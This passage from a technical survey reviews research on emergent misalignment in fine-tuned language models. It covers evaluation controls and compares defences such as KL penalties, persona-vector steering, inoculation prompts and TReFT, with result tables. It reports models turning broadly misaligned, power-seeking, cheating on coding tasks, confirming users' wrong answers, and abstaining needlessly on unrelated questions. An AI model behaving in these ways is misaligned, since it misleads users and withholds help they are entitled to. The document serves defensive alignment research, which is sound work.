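The control data should match the real data in length as well. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, mostly because of a difference in response length. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers removed that difference. The benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one and reports capability, coherence and refusals alongside misalignment. This helps distinguish a model with worse values from one that has only become worse at answering.

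Testing how far a lesson spreads requires varying the task and format as well as the subject. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). They trained a model on harmful answers in one of the twelve combinations and tested it on all of them. Misalignment spread more to the same task in a new subject than to a new task in the same subject. A developer who trains on health advice would therefore overestimate the spread by testing only on tax advice, and underestimate it by testing only on summaries. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that recasting advice data as coding data, or the reverse, significantly reduced misalignment even though the content stayed the same.

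The questions must also give the model a chance to show the behaviour. A request to summarize a passage of mathematics offers few opportunities for coherent misbehaviour, so a good score on it is weak evidence. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate how much opportunity each prompt offered before it saw any answers, and prompts with higher ratings produced more misalignment.

It is hard to predict which unrelated values will change. In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and claiming to be sentient often went with more power-seeking. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts of such side effects had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the results. Testing a wide range of values is therefore better than testing a few likely ones. As a rough yardstick, other traits shifted on average about a quarter as much as the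 intended trait across all of Hunter and colleagues' successful runs.

Side effects can be smaller when the training data are also designed to keep other values unchanged. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025), models learned to rate one value lower and keep their original ratings for the others. On new descriptions, ratings of the target value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points, while the others moved by 0.2 to 0.6.

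The test should use the model the developer intends to release, because a smaller trial model may understate how much alignment the released model would lose. Among the 12 models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), larger ones tended to lose more alignment after medical fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.90.

### Five defences

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2026) compares regularizers by how well they prevent broad misalignment while still letting the model learn the narrow lesson, learn harmless tasks and give coherent answers. The narrow lesson was harmful, but it stands in for any change a fine-tuning service's customer might legitimately want.

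They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 5,400 harmful examples from each of four subjects: code, law, medicine and security. They tested these defences:

- A KL penalty towards the original model, with a coefficient of 0.1, on the same data as the harmful lesson.
- A penalty on the squared distance between the two models' activations at every fifth layer.
- Persona-vector steering. The researchers computed a steering vector that contrasts "evil" with "helpful" instructions and added it to the activations during training. Since the vector already pushes the model towards misbehaviour, the weights have less reason to change in that direction. The vector is absent when the model is in use.
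- An inoculation prompt, which works in a similar way. During training, the model's instructions tell it that it is an evil, malicious assistant, and later they don't.
- Interleaved data, meaning ordinary harmless conversations equal to 5% of the training set. The researchers either picked these at random or selected them by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model.

For the selection, they used models they had deliberately misaligned on other subjects. With L as the average loss per token on an answer, they scored each conversation by

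(L of the misaligned models − L of the aligned model) / (L of the aligned model + a small constant)

An answer with a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones scores about 0.5. A misaligned model is unlikely to give high-scoring answers, so training on them discourages misalignment. Many of these answers were refusals, which the researchers filtered out because training on them made the model less coherent.

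The table averages the 7-billion-parameter model's results over the four subjects. The last column is from separate training runs on arithmetic with altered rules.

| Defence | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, trained subject | Incoherent, general questions | Correct, altered arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Training without a defence | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% | 34.0% |
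| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Squared distance on activations | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% | 34.0% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% | 35.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% | 35.6% |
| Interleaved data, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% | 33.9% |
| Interleaved data, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% | 35.7% |

Adding selected data worked best overall, removing about 95% of the broad misalignment while leaving the narrow lesson intact. At 32 billion parameters it was less effective, leaving 4.5% of general answers misaligned, compared with 0.6% for the persona vector. Raising the added data to 50% of the training set reduced the 4.5% to 0.3%. Each score comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

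The KL penalty prevented broad misalignment but also blocked about half of the narrow lesson. A weaker penalty kept the lesson but let it spread:

| KL coefficient | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, trained subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.04% | 4.5% |

The KL penalty had another drawback in the arithmetic tests. The model trained with it learned ordinary arithmetic normally, but did no better than the untrained model on any version with altered rules, such as one where plus and times trade places, so that 4 + 2 equals 8.

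This failure is worse than we would expect from the objective alone. Suppose the original model gives the token that is correct under the new rules a probability of one in a thousand. With a coefficient of 0.1, the loss is lowest when the trained model gives that token a probability of 91% to 97%, depending on the direction of the KL divergence. Either training stopped far short of the optimum or the code made the penalty stronger than it is in the formula, for example by summing it over tokens while averaging the rest of the loss. A developer who runs the new-task test can catch such a problem without knowing its cause.

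The effect of the KL penalty depends on the new task. Kaczér and colleagues also trained models to answer questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The penalty did no harm on this task, where models scored 44.6% with it and 41.6% without it. Finding an answer in a passage is familiar behaviour even in an unfamiliar language, whereas the arithmetic task requires answers that contradict the arithmetic the original model learned.

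The persona vector failed on a different task, in which the researchers used reinforcement learning to improve a smaller model's mathematics. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a defence but fell to 38% with the vector. It reached 88% with the KL penalty and 89% to 94% with interleaved data, depending on the amount added. The vector probably failed because the model generates its own training answers in reinforcement learning, and the vector distorts them. The same problem could arise in preference optimization when the policy samples the preference pairs during training.

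The penalty on activations had almost no effect, even when its coefficient varied a hundredfold. It was probably too weak throughout that range, so the result doesn't show that such penalties can't work.

### Which prompts the defence covers

Kaczér and colleagues computed the KL penalty only on the harmful training data. As in the earlier example of political prompts, such a penalty doesn't distinguish a narrow policy from a broad one. It must have reduced the misalignment mainly by limiting how much the model learned, which fits the fact that the narrow lesson was lost too. Interleaved data include other subjects, so they do distinguish the two policies.

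Other researchers computed the penalty on general prompts, and it did much better. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried seven ways of using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to stop the harm from spreading. The methods included mixing the examples into the training data, penalizing changes in internal activations, and removing the part of each update that conflicted with the examples. A KL penalty on the examples beat the more elaborate methods. Mixing the examples into the training data taught the model those particular answers but didn't keep it aligned elsewhere, and giving them enough weight to prevent misalignment weakened the main lesson. Every method had some trade-off between learning the task and staying aligned.

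The KL penalty probably makes better use of each example than imitation does, because it compares the whole next-token distribution with the reference model's. Imitation rewards only the token in the example, which the reference model might not have written.

Such examples can still fail outside the domains they cover. The same researchers trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors, on data in which users' proposed answers were always correct. The model became more likely to confirm wrong answers about mathematics, capital cities and medicine. Examples of correcting users about capitals did not stop it from confirming wrong divisors. A developer should therefore test the model on domains that appear in neither the preference pairs nor the prompts used for the penalty.

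### Lessons attached to the template

Chat software wraps every user message in the same template, usually with standard instructions before the message and a marker after it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues propose in *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* that fine-tuning can tie a lesson to these shared tokens, so that the lesson then affects every conversation.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice, and its average alignment score on general questions was then 40.8. Small changes to the text before the user's message, such as different capitalization, raised the average to 65.5, while similar changes to the message itself had almost no effect on average. The researchers then replaced what the model had stored in its attention layers for the opening tokens with the original model's values. The score rose to 90.4, although the rest of the network was still fine-tuned.

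Their remedy, token-regularized fine-tuning (TReFT), penalizes changes to those stored values, called keys and values, during training. For each chosen token and layer, the penalty is

‖k − k_ref‖² / ‖k_ref‖² + ‖v − v_ref‖² / ‖v_ref‖²

where k and v are the key and value vectors and "ref" marks the original model's. The penalty makes it harder to learn the lesson through tokens that every conversation shares, which favours policies that depend on the user's question. The next table compares defences for Llama-3.1-8B trained on bad legal advice. A low score on legal questions means that the model learned the lesson.

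| Defence | Alignment, general questions | Alignment, legal questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 13.3 |
| Interleaved data | 64.1 | 15.3 |
| KL on the training data | 66.5 | 19.5 |
| KL on general data | 68.8 | 20.3 |
| TReFT on the opening tokens | 85.6 | 27.7 |
| TReFT on the user's question | 91.0 | 79.0 |
| TReFT on all tokens | 91.5 | 76.9 |

Applying the penalty to the user's question blocked most of the lesson, while applying it to the opening tokens mainly stopped the lesson from spreading. So the choice of tokens has a large effect on the prior, even with the same formula.

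The lesson depends on different tokens in different models. In Qwen3-8B, restoring the tokens after the user's message had an effect, but restoring the opening tokens did not. Before choosing tokens for the penalty, a developer should therefore train a model without the penalty and try restoring each part of the template. A check that takes less work is to include several versions of the standard instructions among the paraphrases. If the behaviour disappears when only those instructions change, it depends on them.

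### What each result reveals

The table gives the most likely explanation for each pattern, assuming that the controls have ruled out drift and loss of coherence.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The trained behaviour barely changes | The penalty outweighs the data or training was too short. Little spread elsewhere then says nothing about containment. |
| The trained behaviour changes, but paraphrases don't | The model learned particular wording, as implicit reward models often do. |
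| Paraphrases change, but other domains don't | The prior favours a narrow policy, perhaps because the penalty covers prompts from those domains. |
| Other domains change, but unrelated values don't | The prior makes it easy to change this value as a whole. |
| Unrelated values change too | The easiest change was a broad one, such as a persona or a shift attached to the template. |
| The model can't learn the new task | The regularizer resists anything the reference model finds improbable, including harmless behaviour. |

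Two regularizers can perform alike on one test and differ on another. In experiments by Kaczér and colleagues, the KL penalty and the persona vector both prevented broad misalignment and weakened the narrow lesson. But they failed on different new tasks. The KL penalty stopped the model from learning the altered arithmetic, and the persona vector stopped it from improving at mathematics through reinforcement learning.

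When results are partial, the sizes of the effects need to be compared. After subtraction of the untrained model's rates, misalignment on general questions without a defence was 54% as large as misalignment in the trained subject. It was 8% as large with the KL penalty and 3% as large with selected data. These ratios are safe to compare only between models that learned the lesson equally well, which is true of the model without a defence and the one trained on selected data.

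### When the lesson should spread

A developer who teaches a model to admit uncertainty about health probably wants it to do so about tax as well. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that good behaviour can spread from one domain to others. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with health conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution. This model did better than one trained on the usual data with the same amount of computation on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and its average score across all 19 was 11.3 points higher. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

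Imitation can have similar effects. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples that followed a written constitution improved safety in categories left out of the training data. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), models that learned to admit simple mistakes also became more honest in situations far from their training, including about hidden objectives. Askin and colleagues tested twelve combinations of subject and task and found that good examples from almost any one of them could realign a misaligned model on all twelve.

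A regularizer that stops harmful lessons from spreading may also stop good ones, since its penalty doesn't depend on whether a change is good. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to abstain from answering legal questions. The model also abstained on 68% of unrelated questions when trained without TReFT, and on 20% when trained with it. They counted this as a success because they wanted the behaviour to stay narrow, but a developer teaching a general habit of caution would count it as a failure.

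Before training, the developer should therefore decide where the behaviour ought to change, and choose the preference pairs and the penalty's prompts accordingly.

Selected data may stop a harmful lesson from spreading without stopping an honest one. A model that has become more honest in every domain can still give most of the selected answers, while a broadly misaligned model assigns them low probability. A developer could test this by training one model on an honest lesson and another on a harmful one, with the same selected data in both runs, and comparing how far each lesson spreads to other domains.
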